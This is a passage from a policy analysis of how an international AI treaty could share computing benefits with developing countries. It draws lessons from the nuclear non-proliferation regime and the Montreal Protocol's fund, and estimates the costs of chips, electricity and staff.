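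The help has still done some good. In the 1990s the IAEA supported a campaign that eradicated the tsetse fly from Zanzibar's main island by releasing sterilized males, and it helps countries set up radiotherapy for cancer. Both are much cheaper than nuclear power, which few poor countries have. South Africa still has the only working nuclear power station in Africa, in large part because of the cost of reactors, which Article IV does not oblige anyone to pay.

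NPT members also saw India get similar benefits without joining the treaty. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, exempted India from its usual condition that a buyer place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. India could then import reactors and fuel for civilian use while keeping its weapons. The AI drafts would be stricter, since they call for refusing chip sales to non-members by default. That rule would be harder to keep if a large country outside the treaty offered to buy many chips.

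The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a better model for financing. Under the protocol's 1990 amendments, rich members contribute to the fund on a scale based on their UN dues, and the fund pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals. China and India stayed out of the protocol until members had agreed to this arrangement. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund received $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year, for a much narrower purpose than the IAEA's. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that runs it.

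The protocol also lets a developing country formally report that it cannot meet its obligations because the money or technology did not arrive. The members may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals, partly because of the fund and partly because industry found affordable substitutes.

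An AI fund could copy this for the direct costs of compliance. If the Kenyan laboratory had to move its 64 chips to a monitored facility, it could bill the fund for the move. The cost to India of not training a model would be much harder to measure, and India would have a reason to exaggerate it. If a payment to a country was late, a treaty could excuse late registers and reports, but it could not safely excuse the country from the training cap.

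### Who would pay for the chips

Giving 1,000 H100s to each of 130 developing countries under a treaty would cost about $4 billion at 2025 prices. If the chips lasted five years, that would be about $800 million a year, excluding buildings, power and staff, or two and a half times what the Multilateral Fund spends annually. The 130,000 chips would make up less than 1% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. The leading states could afford this, so the main obstacle is getting them to promise it.

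Proposals have mostly left that promise vague. The World Internet Conference recommends training, knowledge sharing and resource support for developing countries, and cites the technical assistance programs of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization as models. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues that international cooperation is necessary because markets and national policies cannot distribute AI's benefits fairly. Forethought's proposal is more definite, promising non-members in good standing a share of profits.

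Spreading the chips over 130 sites would also create a safety problem, because each cluster could reach the MIRI cap in about a month. Stauffacher's idea of regional computing centers would help, because ten centers with 13,000 chips each would be easier to inspect and large enough for satellites to find. The MIRI agreement would also let large data centers stay where they are under monitoring, while smaller clusters might have to move. The members of each region would have to agree on who used the chips and when, a familiar problem for shared telescopes and particle accelerators.

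### Electricity and skilled staff

Brookings' *How to Bridge the Global AI Divide* reports that only 32 countries host data centers specialized for AI, and that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. Stauffacher argues that donated hardware is useless without power, internet connections and engineers, and that donors should therefore pay for all of them together.

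Stauffacher also says that data centers need gigawatts of uninterrupted power. The largest ones do, but a small country would need far less. A thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 1.5 megawatts, or 13 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2 million a year, much less than replacing the chips every five years.

In some of the poorest countries, where people use about 150 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year each, the cluster would use as much as nearly 90,000 people. A government would have to show that the chips did more good than the same power would do in homes and clinics. Frequent power cuts would also waste expensive hardware, and engineers who learned to run the cluster could earn far more abroad.

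A country could avoid most of these problems by using chips located elsewhere. India is one possible provider from the Global South that was discussed at the New Delhi summit. According to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), India planned to deploy more than 38,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip used for most AI, as public infrastructure. Saurabh Garg outlined a proposed platform, Maitri, for sharing AI resources. For many low-income countries, time on a cluster in India could be worth more than owning chips, provided that access was reliable.

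### Whether access could be cut off

The power to withdraw chips makes the treaty easier to enforce but makes the offer of chips less valuable. Under the website draft, the council could order a country that broke the rules to give up its AI hardware. A country that broke no rules could also lose the use of its chips if the agency could not verify how they were being used, and the draft provides no compensation for that loss.

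Suppliers can cut off access without a treaty, too. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi. War can also disrupt access. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centers in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighboring countries that had no part in the fighting.

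In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), two of the researchers behind the MIRI agreement asked what recourse there would be if a party that controlled AI development alone broke an agreement to share its benefits. They left the question open. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (2026), Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues want the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of lasting access to computing, data, models and platforms. The G7 countries could promise that for their own companies, but not for China's.

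The nuclear regime offers countries some assurance of reactor fuel. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, funded by $150 million from donors. A country that cannot buy reactor fuel because of a political dispute can apply to buy some of the reserve, so it has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. The reserve held about 90 tonnes when the agency filled it in 2019, roughly enough for one large reactor core.

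A stockpile of AI chips would go out of date, so a treaty would do better to reserve working capacity in several countries. If Washington cut off a member's access, that member could switch to clusters in India or Switzerland. The treaty could also require a council finding and several months' notice before anyone cut off a civilian service, except in emergencies. These protections would only slightly weaken the threat that keeps members obedient, because a country planning to cheat would still lose its supply eventually.

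### Whether open models make the offer less valuable

The market may already provide some of what a treaty promises. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries can use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that benefit-sharing could become redundant if AI keeps spreading this way. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whether or not their country has joined a treaty. A treaty that offered only access to models like these would therefore give non-leading states very little.

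The best closed models would be a more valuable offer, but neither draft requires their owners to share them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. That seems plausible for countries such as India, which would have more reason to develop their own models if they could not rely on anyone else's.

Open models make the offer of chips more valuable, however, because running them takes chips. A non-member could start with the chips it already had. By the same arithmetic as before, 16 H100s could serve a 70-billion-parameter model to about 200,000 people, which is enough for a ministry or a university but not for a country of 50 million. Serving everyone in that country would take about 4,000 chips, and once the treaty was in force, the government would have to join to buy them from a member.
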